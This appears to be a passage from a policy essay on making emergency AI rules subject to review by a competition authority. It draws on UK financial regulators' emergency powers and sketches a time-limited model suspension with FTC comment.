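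But most safety rules are not made in emergencies. The EU took more than three years to turn the AI Act from a proposal into law, and British ministers have been discussing AI legislation since 2024. A CMA opinion due within six weeks would delay neither. South Korea already requires ministries to consult its competition authority before they make rules that restrict competition, so it does not need a separate procedure for AI.

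British financial law lets regulators make emergency rules without first consulting the public. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can do this if the delay would endanger the banks it supervises, though it must still consult the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA can restrict a dangerous financial product without consultation, but only for up to 12 months. From January 2020, it used this power to stop companies marketing speculative "mini-bonds" to most ordinary investors. It consulted on the ban while the ban was in force, then made it permanent a year later. The time limit means that a regulator has to defend an emergency rule if it wants to keep it.

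Another option is to leave rules in place and review them regularly. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* originally let the Treasury arrange such reviews of stock market listing rules to look for any "significantly adverse effect on competition". This doesn't delay the rules, but the reviewer may find the harm only after smaller companies have left the market.

A time limit and an early review could have worked together in June. Suppose the law had let the Commerce Department suspend a model immediately for 30 days, but required it to send the order and its reasons to the FTC that evening. The FTC would have had 14 days to comment, and the department could have renewed the order only if it published a reply. The comment would have been due on 26 June, and the order would have expired on 12 July. Anthropic's models would have gone offline just as quickly. Before the government decided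 to lift the controls, the FTC could have asked about the comparable models that were still on sale.

Secrecy would be harder to deal with than speed. The American test for covered models is classified, so a few FTC staff would need security clearance to see the evidence and comment usefully on it. The published advice might have to leave out why officials thought a model dangerous, but the FTC could still say which companies an order affected and whether the order treated them alike.

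Even a two-week review could come too late for some companies. Anthropic has many products and could survive 19 days without two of them, but a start-up that earned all its revenue from one model might lose its customers in that time and not win them back, even if reviewers later found the order unfair.
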